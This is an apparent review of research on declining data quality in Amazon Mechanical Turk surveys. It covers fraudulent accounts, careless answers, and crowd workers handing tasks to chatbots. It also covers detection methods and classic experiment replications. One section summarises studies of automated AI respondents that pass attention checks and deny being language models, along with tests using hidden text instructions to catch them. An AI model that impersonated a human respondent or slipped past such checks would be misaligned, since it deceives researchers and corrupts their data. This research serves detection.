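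Amazon gave some workers a "Masters" label for what it called "superior performance while completing thousands of tasks". Like the approval rate, the label was based on work for other requesters, and it belonged to an account, which could pass to someone else. A label for the best workers is little evidence of how good the rest were, so its existence doesn't support Kay's (2025) inference, in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, that the average worker was poor.

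An entry test checked more directly whether a worker could do the task, because it could use the task itself. One project required workers to score at least 70% on three questions to continue. Those who failed were not paid for their answers. Requesters could avoid this by using Kummerfeld's preferred method, which was to pay a broad group for a short first task and invite back the people who did it well. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, report that combining this method with a commercial filtering service cut their unusable responses to about a tenth of the level with the service alone.

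An entry test shows what a worker can do when she is trying to get in, and she may try less hard afterwards. Workers could also lie on some entry questions, and they had a reason to when a study admitted only people with a certain illness or job. Gelman (2017), in *From 2013: Don't trust the Turk*, quotes four studies by Jesse Chandler and Gabriele Paolacci in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves in this way.

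Gold questions measured accuracy during the work, but they were no use in opinion surveys. Survey researchers instead used attention checks, such as an item that told workers to choose "strongly disagree". A correct response showed only that the worker had read that item. Experienced workers recognised the format, and careful people sometimes missed a check. According to Cuskley and Sulik, 14% to 18% of motivated or supervised participants fail such checks in person, and up to 28% of unmotivated ones do.

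A careless worker could also pass by luck. In a study of people's beliefs about free will, large numbers of workers passed some checks and similarly large numbers failed others. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension* suggests that many workers clicked at random but favoured the right-hand end of the scale, so they passed when the correct answer was on the right and failed when it was on the left.

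### The 2018 alarm

In the summer of 2018, several researchers suddenly found large numbers of nonsensical answers in their surveys. *After the Bot Scare*, published soon afterward by Moss and Litman of the recruitment company CloudResearch, found that the suspicious answers came through server farms, which workers were using to hide their locations. The evidence suggested that the answers came from people outside the United States taking surveys meant for Americans, rather than from bots, the automatic form-filling programs that many had blamed.

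When shown a picture of an aubergine, a little over half of the workers with hidden locations chose the Indian English word "brinjal" rather than the American "eggplant", a clue that they might be in India. Others appeared to be in Venezuela, where inflation was heading towards 1,000,000%. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) describes a forum thread about getting round Amazon's identity checks by having a relative in the United States open an account for someone abroad.

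Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, re-examined 38 surveys with almost 25,000 respondents. They looked up each respondent's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, in a commercial database. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had hidden or foreign connections. The figure was already above 15% in April 2015, when few people were worried.

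They then ran two new surveys with extra checks. For example, they asked for a birth year at the start and an age at the end, and flagged people whose answers didn't match. They also flagged anyone who gave an impossible home town such as "Texas, Texas" or couldn't say what the survey had been about.

| Connection | Failed a quality check, August 2018 | Failed a quality check, September 2018 | Passed both attention checks, September 2018 |
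|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US address | 2.8% | 8.6% | 58.7% |
| Hidden location | 23.9% | 48.2% | 31.1% |
| Foreign address | 32.0% | 31.9% | 41.0% |

Location was a good warning sign, though in August three-quarters of workers with hidden locations passed every quality check. Some of them may have been Americans protecting their privacy, but other results suggest that the checks were too easy. Political party and ideology had a correlation of 0.86 among workers with ordinary US addresses but only 0.45 among those with hidden locations. Workers with hidden locations also got fewer of four questions about American politics right, even though they spent 135 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds for the other group, and were probably looking up the answers.

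The usual attention checks removed only some of the workers with suspect connections. In September, these workers made up 26.9% of all respondents and 17.3% of those who passed both checks. Many workers with ordinary connections also failed, so a requester who accepted only people who passed both checks would have discarded more ordinary workers than suspect ones.

Kennedy and colleagues found almost no sign of bots. In August, six people stopped at a test designed to block automated programs, and in September nobody did. In an experiment in the August survey, including the suspect workers' answers made the measured effects about 13% smaller but didn't change the conclusions.

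Other studies found more serious damage. For *An MTurk Crisis* (2020), Chmielewski and Kucker collected data in four waves before, during and after that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more workers failed validity checks, a standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems.

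Douglas Ahler, Carrie Roush and Gaurav Sood surveyed 2,000 workers that August. Everyone who took a bot test passed it, but about 20% of responses had IP addresses that were foreign, blacklisted, missing or repeated. About 5% came from an address that appeared more than once. Housemates may have sent some of these, but the researchers thought it more likely that people were using several accounts.

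Researchers responded by blocking suspect connections before a survey began. Kennedy and colleagues tried this on a survey that 406 workers attempted, and the software turned away 85. One of the 85 said they were an American travelling abroad. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a large project that added a similar check to the approval filter. Amazon began requiring official identification from American workers, monitored connections and devices, and closed sites that traded accounts.

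Suspect addresses became less common, but overall quality didn't recover. In a July 2020 survey by Ahler and colleagues, about 10% of responses came from suspect addresses, half the earlier share. But the share of workers who claimed two or more unlikely traits, such as gang membership or an artificial limb, rose from 6% to 21%. Ahler and colleagues suspected joking as well as inattention, since over 14% of workers admitted giving humorous or insincere answers. They classified 27% of responses as untrustworthy, up from 25% in 2018. In a related survey that summer, such responses made an experiment's measured effect 28% smaller.

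### The 2.6% sample

The most quoted figure about Mechanical Turk's decline comes from a mental health survey by Margaret Webb and June Tangney. They wanted people aged 18 to 24, and they had paid extra for Amazon's age filter and required an approval rate above 95%. In 90 minutes, 529 people responded. Webb and Tangney then removed most of them in stages:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
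|---|---|---|
| Wrong age or language | 193 | 336 |
| Twice failed a quiz on the consent form | 136 | 200 |
| Did not finish | 60 | 140 |
| Failed an attention check | 16 | 124 |
| Finished in under 20 minutes | 47 | 77 |
| Gave strange answers to open questions | 63 | 14 |

The 14 who remained were 2.6% of the original group, and Webb and Tangney described their responses as the only valid data from human beings. They published the result in 2022 as a warning based on one experience. Many readers took it as a measure of the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney had said it was not.

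Cuskley and Sulik object that most of the 529 never took part. Being ineligible, failing the consent quiz or giving up is not evidence of bad answers, and between a quarter and nearly half of participants fail such quizzes in person. Of the 140 people who finished the survey, 77 (55%) passed the checks on attention and time. That is close to the roughly 60% of unfiltered workers who gave acceptable data in another study.

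The survey also took 45 to 50 minutes, more than twice what Cuskley and Sulik consider a reasonable maximum, and apparently paid about $6. Workers had to write lists of ten sentences about themselves. Bored workers had good reason to rush, so the survey's design probably caused some of the carelessness found in the responses.

Cuskley and Sulik are less convincing about the last 63 removals. They point out that people in their early twenties might expect to "get married" or "buy a car", but several respondents gave the same phrases in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. These respondents may have copied from one another, or one person may have used several accounts, so the repeated answers need not have come from a bot. The study they criticise shows how badly a long survey could go with Amazon's filters alone, but 2.6% is not a sensible estimate of how many workers were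 human or careful.

### Vetted lists and rival platforms

CloudResearch answered such complaints by saying that good workers were still on Mechanical Turk and that its tools could find them. It tested about 165,000 workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked the other 65,000. Requesters could then limit a task to workers on the approved list. The list was based on how people had done on the company's own tests, so it too could go out of date, and requesters had to trust CloudResearch's judgement of good work.

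In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, David Hauser and colleagues compared 900 workers from the two lists and an ordinary sample. Cuskley and Sulik cite this study as finding that 60% of data was acceptable without filtering, and say that CloudResearch's service substantially reduced the unusable share. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues compared samples from before and after the vetting began and found that psychological questionnaires became more reliable and valid. Both teams included CloudResearch employees, and the company stood to profit if academics believed the results.

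Researchers without that interest reached a similar conclusion. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants. People from CloudResearch and from Prolific, a platform designed for academic studies, were more likely than ordinary Mechanical Turk workers to pass attention checks, follow instructions and give meaningful answers. They also did better than a commercial panel and a group of students, so the problem was not confined to Mechanical Turk.

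Careless answers cancelled out much of Mechanical Turk's price advantage. Douglas and colleagues offered the same basic pay on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, but spent $4.36 per good respondent on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific. Many requesters paid less on Mechanical Turk, so the gap may have been smaller for them.

Eyal Peer and colleagues, a team that included Prolific employees, also compared the platforms. Like Douglas and colleagues, they found that filtered CloudResearch samples were as good as Prolific's or sometimes better. That finding is somewhat more credible because it favoured Prolific's competitor. It also means that good and bad samples could come from the same crowd at about the same time, depending on who chose the workers.

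### What it means for a crowd to get worse

In 2021, researchers were again complaining about bad data, and many blamed people who had joined the platform after losing jobs in the pandemic. In *Mechanical Turk – The Poisoned Well?*, the psychologist Todd Gureckis asked what it could mean for a labour market to "degrade", and pointed out that more workers should mean more competition and therefore better work. An unemployed bartender or actor is also probably capable of doing a psychology experiment.

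Gureckis thought it more likely that a growing share of workers needed the money and had become efficient at earning it. They looked for shortcuts, and some used software to fill in forms. That may be part of the explanation, but the motive wasn't new, since money already dominated discussion on the Turker Nation forum years earlier.

A crowd's work can also get worse without any worker changing. Gureckis compares this to a small town whose most capable workers move to the city. Suppose 80 of 100 workers are careful and half of them leave for a better-paying platform. The share of careless workers rises from 20% to 33%. If careless workers also do three times as many tasks per hour, as in the earlier example about pay, their share of the answers rises from 43% to 60%. Workers did leave for rivals such as Prolific, but none of these studies tracked individual workers to see whether the careful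 ones left first.

Screening can become less effective even if the workers stay the same. Once a credential gives access to better-paid tasks, people have a reason to earn it and sell the account. A worker can record her clicks in a survey, add some random variation and replay them from other accounts, which would get past a check that never changes. Gureckis suggests drawing questions at random from a large pool, so that cheating takes more work. But harder checks tire honest workers, so the ideal check takes little effort to pass honestly and much more to cheat.

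His own results show how much the workers' apparent quality depended on the study. In one, 300 people had to reread complicated instructions until they answered every question about them correctly. About 16% needed more than three rounds, and one person needed 22. In another, nearly 40% failed simple questions about how physical objects behave. But he had also recently repeated an experiment from 2013 and got much the same result.

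Screening workers by task count may have become less effective over time. In July 2020, Ahler and colleagues found that at most 10% of responses were bad among workers who reported completing more than 1,000 tasks, compared with 35% overall. These workers were also faster, perhaps because they had more practice at surveys. Four years later, a somewhat lower threshold was almost useless.

### The samples from 2024

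Kay tested that threshold with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so answers to the two should correlate negatively. Kay recruited two samples on Mechanical Turk, one open to any American worker and the other limited to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Kay also recruited people from Prolific and from Connect, CloudResearch's own platform.

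| Sample | Correlation between "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" | Pairs clearly negative | Pairs clearly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect (100 people) | −0.56 | 21 | 0 |
| Prolific (100) | −0.48 | 23 | 0 |
| Mechanical Turk, open (400) | 0.46 | 0 | 26 |
| Mechanical Turk, qualified (600) | 0.27 | 0 | 26 |
| Open, after screening (211) | 0.29 | 0 | 18 |
| Qualified, after screening (232) | 0.02 | 1 | 7 |

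The correlations became positive because careless people tend to give the same or similar answers to everything. Someone who clicks "agree" all the way down, for example, appears both talkative and quiet. Random answers would have moved the correlations towards zero instead. A researcher who relied on these samples could have found the opposite of the truth. Careless answers that are biased in the same direction also make voting less reliable.

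For the last two rows, Kay removed people who answered too fast, gave the same response to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47% of the open sample and 61% of the qualified one. The workers with better records were more likely to fail, which suggests that requesters had long been approving careless work.

The only pair whose correlation became clearly negative was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican". Kay suspects that workers took more care over these statements because they expected the answers to qualify them for future studies. If so, many of them could read and answer a question properly when they thought their answer would affect their income.

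Kay concludes that data from the platform "simply cannot be trusted". That seems fair for an ordinary survey in 2024, but it doesn't mean every worker was careless. Fewer than half of the Mechanical Turk workers tended to answer contradictory statements in the same direction (48% of the open sample and 43% of the qualified sample), compared with about 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific. Kay didn't test CloudResearch's approved list, so a better filter might still have found a good sample.

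The survey also asked people whether they were a large language model. On Connect, everyone said no. In the open Mechanical Turk sample, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about what language they spoke.

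## Workers who hand the task to a language model

The 37% figure from 2024 doesn't show how many workers were using a language model, because someone who answers "yes" when a survey asks whether they are one may be answering "yes" to everything. Researchers have looked for better evidence since mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

### Why a worker would do it

If a task pays $1 for a 100-word summary of a medical abstract, a worker who writes it by hand in about four minutes earns about $15 an hour. If she can paste the abstract into a chatbot and paste the reply back in one minute, she earns $60 an hour. The requester would have to reject three-quarters of the chatbot's summaries before writing summaries by hand paid as well.

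Random clicking was risky for workers because the answers were often visibly bad, and a requester could reject them. She is unlikely to reject nearly as many summaries written by a chatbot, which are usually fluent, cover the main points, and may be better than what the worker would have written. Checks that once caught automated answers now miss them. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024), the best practice until recently was to ask people to justify their answers in writing, which chatbots do well.

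A requester who only wants a good summary could ask the model herself for a fraction of the price. Requesters who pay people often want to find out what people think or how they write, or they need human answers to compare with a model's. For these purposes, a clumsy answer from a person is better than a polished one from a model. The same is true for anyone who wants to build a larger system out of human judgement, because any part that a model completes contains no human judgement.

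### The first estimate

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate of how many Mechanical Turk workers were using language models to do their tasks. The study repeated part of a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost when people summarise a text. The experiment makes sense only if people write the summaries. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers summarised abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* for $1 per summary. They sent in 48 summaries, or 46 without duplicates.

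Ready-made detectors worked badly. GPTZero, for example, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier on the 16 original abstracts, 128 human summaries from 2019 and 320 summaries that ChatGPT had written from the workers' instructions. It correctly classified 99% of summaries that weren't in its training data.

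The classifier gave each of the 46 new summaries a probability of being ChatGPT's work. It scored 21 summaries (46%) above 50% and 15 (33%) above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from using these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is wider, from 20% to 61% across both cut-offs.

A script also recorded what workers typed and pasted. The classifier didn't use this record, so the researchers could check its results against it. Five workers had typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, but many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. The more suspicious cases were 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the abstract. The classifier attributed ten of them to ChatGPT, even at the stricter cut-off.

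The two kinds of evidence agree, but five typed summaries are too few for a strong test. A classifier that mislabelled one in five human-written summaries as machine-written would still get five in a row right about a third of the time. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a model, so the estimate is weak evidence about workers who were labelling photographs.

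### Asking workers to stop

In July 2023 the researchers repeated the task on Prolific with new colleagues. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, first gave it to 168 people without mentioning AI and estimated that 33% to 35% of them used a model. They then divided 720 people among nine versions, which combined three ways of asking with three levels of difficulty. These are the estimated shares who used a model:

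| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI, and that researchers would check | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure could easily be off by five percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. Asking people to use their own words had no clear effect. An outright ban combined with an obstacle cut the estimated share of people using a model by almost half, to about one in six.

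Prevention also had drawbacks. Among the summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written, those written under the ban kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. One possible reason is that the ban made some weaker writers do the work themselves. Disabling the paste function also removes one of the best clues that a worker used a chatbot, because retyping the chatbot's answer by hand looks like ordinary typing in the records.

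Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. The researchers were nearly certain that 31 people had used it, because those people had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in blank lines that ChatGPT's website adds to copied text. Only 11 of the 31 admitted it, despite a promise that this wouldn't affect their pay or their account.

Nobody has yet shown whether better pay would reduce workers' use of language models. In 2026, researchers at Columbia University and the University of Illinois registered a trial of pay and bonuses, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, but it has no results so far.

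### Later estimates

Self-reports suggest that the habit was common on Prolific too. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants said they had at some point used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions. Most of them did so only sometimes, so the share of answers that models wrote should be lower. Xu told Stanford Graduate School of Business that a colleague had noticed answers that were unusually long, had few typing errors and lacked the usual snark.

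Studies that recorded typing on Prolific in 2025 produced lower figures. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystroke records from three studies with 928 participants. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter this. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit on language model use, since people copy text for other reasons, but one answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

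Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They judged from pasting, typing, timing and the answers that 8% of the 50 people on Prolific had used a language model, compared with 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may have been the same person.

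Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent workers from using language models. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had used it. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced the use of models but made the data worse, apparently because workers who could no longer paste answers didn't write good ones themselves.

### Surveys with nobody there

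In all of these cases, a person might at least have read the question. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that completed whole surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. A capable program would also have denied being a language model in the 2024 survey, so there is another reason to suspect that many of the workers who said "yes" were careless people.

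Westwood's experiment showed that such a program is possible, but not that workers were using one. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping an account active on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Two groups have since measured how often automated answers occur.

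The first group, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, used Prolific's own detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people. Gordon concluded that the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned form-filling scripts. Westwood pointed out that outsiders couldn't test the tool and that Prolific had a financial interest in the result.

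Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published tests for detecting AI agents in online surveys in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried the tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests checked for unnatural typing. Others used questions that a machine can answer but most people can't, or instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41% among 100 people recruited from Mechanical Turk.

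Programs built by experts who hadn't seen the tests failed every time. One expert who knew the tests in advance built a program that passed every test it attempted, but completing a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23. Undetected programs were probably uncommon at the time of the study, though this depends on prices, which keep falling.

The three recent figures for Mechanical Turk (16%, 41% and 84%) differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used a model for at least one written answer. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used tests meant to catch programs, which may miss people who improve their own answers with a chatbot and may flag people who paste in answers they have looked up. The samples were small, and no study could confirm who had written what. Still, all three found a much larger problem on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere.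 By the platform's last two years, requesters had little reason to assume that a person had written a fluent paragraph they received.

### What researchers do about it

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers. But people who worry about the problem were more likely to take part.

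All but three of the 44 had expected workers to use models, and about three-quarters of those had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. To spot model-written answers, they relied mainly on a style that sounded like AI and on suspiciously fast work. Only five used automatic detectors. More than half excluded the suspect answers, while six kept them in the data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

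### Finding copied labels without knowing the right ones

When a worker only picks labels, there is no writing style to examine for signs of a language model. For this case, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, used a form of peer prediction that scores workers by how much more often their answers match other workers' answers to the same question than to different questions.

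Workers can raise their scores under that rule by coordinating, and a shared chatbot makes this easy. Suppose half of a set of online comments are toxic, a careful reader judges 90% of them correctly, and a chatbot judges 70% correctly. Two careful readers agree on 82% of the comments, and their answers to different comments match 50% of the time, so they score 82 − 50 = 32 points. Two workers who paste in the same chatbot's answers agree on every comment, so they score 100 − 50 = 50 points.

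To prevent this, the requester gets her own set of answers from the chatbot. She separates the comments it calls toxic from those it calls harmless, and calculates the score within each group:

score = P(agree on the same comment | chatbot's answer) − P(agree on different comments | chatbot's answer)

She then averages the scores, giving more weight to the larger group. In effect, workers earn points only for agreement that the chatbot's answers can't explain. Where the chatbot says "toxic", two copiers also say "toxic" every time, so they agree equally often on the same comment and on different ones, and they score zero. Careful readers notice many of the chatbot's mistakes. They agree on 82% of the comments in this group, but their answers to different comments match only 55% of the time, so they score 27 points.

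Zhang, Pang and colleagues proved two guarantees. The stronger one covers every way of cheating, including reading the comment and then mixing one's own view with the chatbot's. Honest work scores at least as well as any cheating, apart from a small error, if the requester's chatbot answers account for nearly everything the workers' chatbot answers share with one another and with the truth. The weaker one covers workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. It requires only that, after the requester has allowed for her own chatbot's answers, two careful people still agree more than two chatbots do, or than a chatbot and a person do.

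The researchers checked these conditions on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. The stronger condition generally failed, because even separate runs of the same model had more in common than the requester's run could explain. The weaker one held when the requester used the same model as the cheating workers.

They then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheats and measured how often each method scored a genuine worker above a cheat, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With cheats who copied GPT-4, the new method reached 85% on the comparisons, against 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 68% for the Dawid–Skene method. On the social media labels, it was only one or two points better than ordinary peer prediction. Dawid–Skene often did better when all the cheats were guessing or favouring one answer.

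The method ranks workers but doesn't measure what percentage cheated. It also assumes that people are better judges than the model. If the model is better, any agreement among careful workers that the model's answers don't explain may be a shared mistake, and the method would reward them for it. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so this is now a serious limitation for factual questions. It matters less when the requester asks for workers' own preferences.

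### What the data loses

In the 2023 follow-up on Prolific, the summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues attributed to a model were better than the others by one measure, keeping 40% of the abstract's key terms compared with 31%. They were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a scale based on how much wording two summaries of the same abstract share, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

The similarity of language models' answers makes them less useful in a survey of opinion. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. A study of prejudice that included many such answers could make people look kinder and more united than they are.

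Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a shift of this kind when they asked people how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who answered in person. Removing the suspect responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. Some of the shift may have reflected real opinion, since people who let a program answer their surveys probably think it is acceptable.

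Outsourcing also makes experiments less sensitive. The keystroke study on Prolific estimated that, with 9% of participants outsourcing their answers, measured effects could shrink by 10% and researchers could need up to 30% more participants. The smaller effects account for most of that increase, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An effect that is 10% smaller requires about 23% more participants (1/0.9² ≈ 1.23).

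Voting also becomes less reliable, because workers who use the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If three workers on a panel of five paste in the same answer, they decide the result. If the workers and the model are each right 80% of the time, that panel is also right 80% of the time, compared with 94% for five independent workers. If a third of all workers use the model, model users form a majority on about one panel in five. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, they would form one on 97% of panels. A more accurate model would make these panels more accurate, but the requester would still be paying five workers for an answer determined by one model.

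None of this matters much when the requester only needs a correct answer and can check it, or when she is studying how people work with AI. About half of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question on this point accepted some use of models, most often for correcting grammar, while 12% said it was never acceptable. A worker who isn't a native speaker might form her own opinion and ask a chatbot to correct her English, while another might ask the chatbot for an opinion. Both answers will be fluent, and the requester usually can't tell which opinion came from the worker.

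## How far hired workers reason and act like other people

Even when a person did answer, a requester could not assume that they thought and behaved like people elsewhere. Most of the evidence dates from 2008 to 2016, before workers had chatbots to help them. Psychologists and economists had realised the platform could supply thousands of subjects cheaply, and wanted to know whether workers behaved like the students who usually took part in laboratory experiments.

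### Familiar mistakes

Paolacci, Chandler and Ipeirotis (2010), in *Running experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, gave three problems known for misleading people to workers, to students at a university in the American Midwest, and to people they found through online discussion boards.

In the first problem, a disease threatens 600 lives, and the subject chooses between two programmes. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the researcher describes the same programmes by how many people will die, most choose the gamble.

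In the second problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about discrimination as a student, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the third, people read about a doctor's decision and tend to judge it more harshly if the patient did badly, even though the doctor couldn't have known the outcome.

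Workers cost about $1.71 an hour and made all three mistakes about as much as the other two groups did. This is good evidence that they reasoned as other people do. It also limits how far combining their answers can make the reasoning more reliable, because voting can't correct mistakes that most people share.

Workers also treated strangers much as other people did. In *The online laboratory*, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011) had them play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does. A purely selfish player would never cooperate, but workers cooperated about as often as people in a laboratory did. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared pot, workers again behaved much like a group who had played in a classroom, although the online game paid less.

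Horton and colleagues also found that workers cooperated more after exposure to religious words, as an earlier laboratory study had suggested. This is weaker evidence that workers act like other people, because a larger experiment in 2015 found that religious words had no effect on generosity.

### Attention and learning

Choosing between two programmes takes only a minute, but Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013), in *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, wanted to know whether workers could concentrate through a hundred trials in a row, on their own computers and possibly with the television on. They paid workers 10 cents for each of several five-minute tasks that measure how much distracting information slows people down.

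In the best-known of these, the Stroop task, the word "blue" might appear in red letters, and the worker has to type "red". People take longer when the word and the colour conflict. In another, the worker identifies the middle letter in a row such as "ffhff" and has to ignore the letters around it. In a third, a coloured square appears on one side of the screen, and the worker presses a key that may be on the same side or the opposite one. These are the average response times in milliseconds:

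| Task | Workers, no conflict | Workers, conflict | Laboratory, no conflict | Laboratory, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the colour of a word | 859 | 1,152 | 809 | 1,023 |
| Identify the middle letter | 612 | 682 | 604 | 647 |
| Press the key for a coloured square | 556 | 603 | 459 | 481 |

Conflict slowed the workers in every task, as it had slowed laboratory subjects. In the last task the laboratory group was faster overall, but it had more practice because it did six times as many trials. Workers made few mistakes, which suggests that they were trying. The method detected an effect of only 15 milliseconds in a task where a flash drew the worker's attention to one side of the screen just before a target appeared.

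These averages describe only the people who finished. In the Stroop task, Crump and colleagues accepted only workers who could type at least 40 words a minute, and they got complete results for 40 of the 60 places they offered.

One experiment probably failed because of web browsers rather than the workers. Crump and colleagues say that browsers could not reliably display an image as briefly as the experiment required. An arrow flashed on the screen, a row of symbols covered it, and the worker then reported the direction of a second arrow. In the laboratory, a first arrow that pointed the same way as the second had slowed people down if it lasted 48 milliseconds or less, and sped them up if it lasted 64 or more. The workers sped up when it lasted 80 or 96 milliseconds, but showed no clear effect at shorter times.

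The other failure is more relevant to building a reasoning system out of workers, because the task required reasoning. Eight objects differed in features such as colour and texture, and each belonged to group A or group B. Workers guessed an object's group, learned whether they were right, and continued until they had mastered the rule or completed 15 rounds of 16 guesses. Of the six possible rules, the easiest depended on a single feature, such as whether the object was blue, and the hardest more or less required memorising all eight objects.

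Workers learned the easiest rule about as fast as laboratory subjects. They needed nearly twice as many rounds as the laboratory subjects on almost all of the other rules, and many never learned the rule. After 15 rounds, workers were still wrong about 20% of the time on the harder rules, while the laboratory group's error rate had fallen below 10% on every rule except the hardest.

Crump and colleagues first varied the pay, offering one group 75 cents and another $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 for correct answers. The better-paid group learned no more than the other, although it filled up in two hours instead of more than a day and only 11% dropped out, compared with about 25% of the other group.

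Crump and colleagues then noticed from workers' comments that some had thought the rule changed between rounds. In a new version, workers had to answer questions about the instructions, such as whether the rule would change and whether a perfect score was possible. Anyone who got an answer wrong had to reread the instructions. The results then came much closer to those from the laboratory, although workers still had more trouble with the hardest rule. The researchers had also switched to the shapes used in the original experiment, which may explain part of the improvement, but a pilot test had suggested that the shapes made little difference.

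Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from misunderstanding. This is easier to correct in a laboratory, where a confused student can ask the experimenter, than on Mechanical Turk, where a worker had only the text on her screen. Ought's H would also have only written instructions, and in many of the schemes researchers have imagined, another person like her would have written them in a hurry.

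### Subjects who had seen it before

Laboratory subjects are usually new to an experiment, but Mechanical Turk workers could do several in a day. In 2014 Jesse Chandler, Pam Mueller and Gabriele Paolacci combined the records of 132 batches of academic tasks, which 7,498 workers had completed 16,408 times. The busiest 10% of these workers had done 41% of the work.

Practice made workers good at reading instructions. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2016 that workers did better than university students on attention checks in three online studies. They had predicted this because workers had more reason than students to learn to read carefully. The advantage held for unfamiliar checks, so workers had learned more than how to spot a few standard tricks. Workers also responded more strongly than students to a tiny change in a question's wording.

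Samples from 2018 onwards were much worse, partly because of fraudulent accounts. The 2016 result still counts against the idea that strangers paid small sums are always inattentive. A student who takes part for course credit may have less reason to concentrate than a worker worried about her approval rate.

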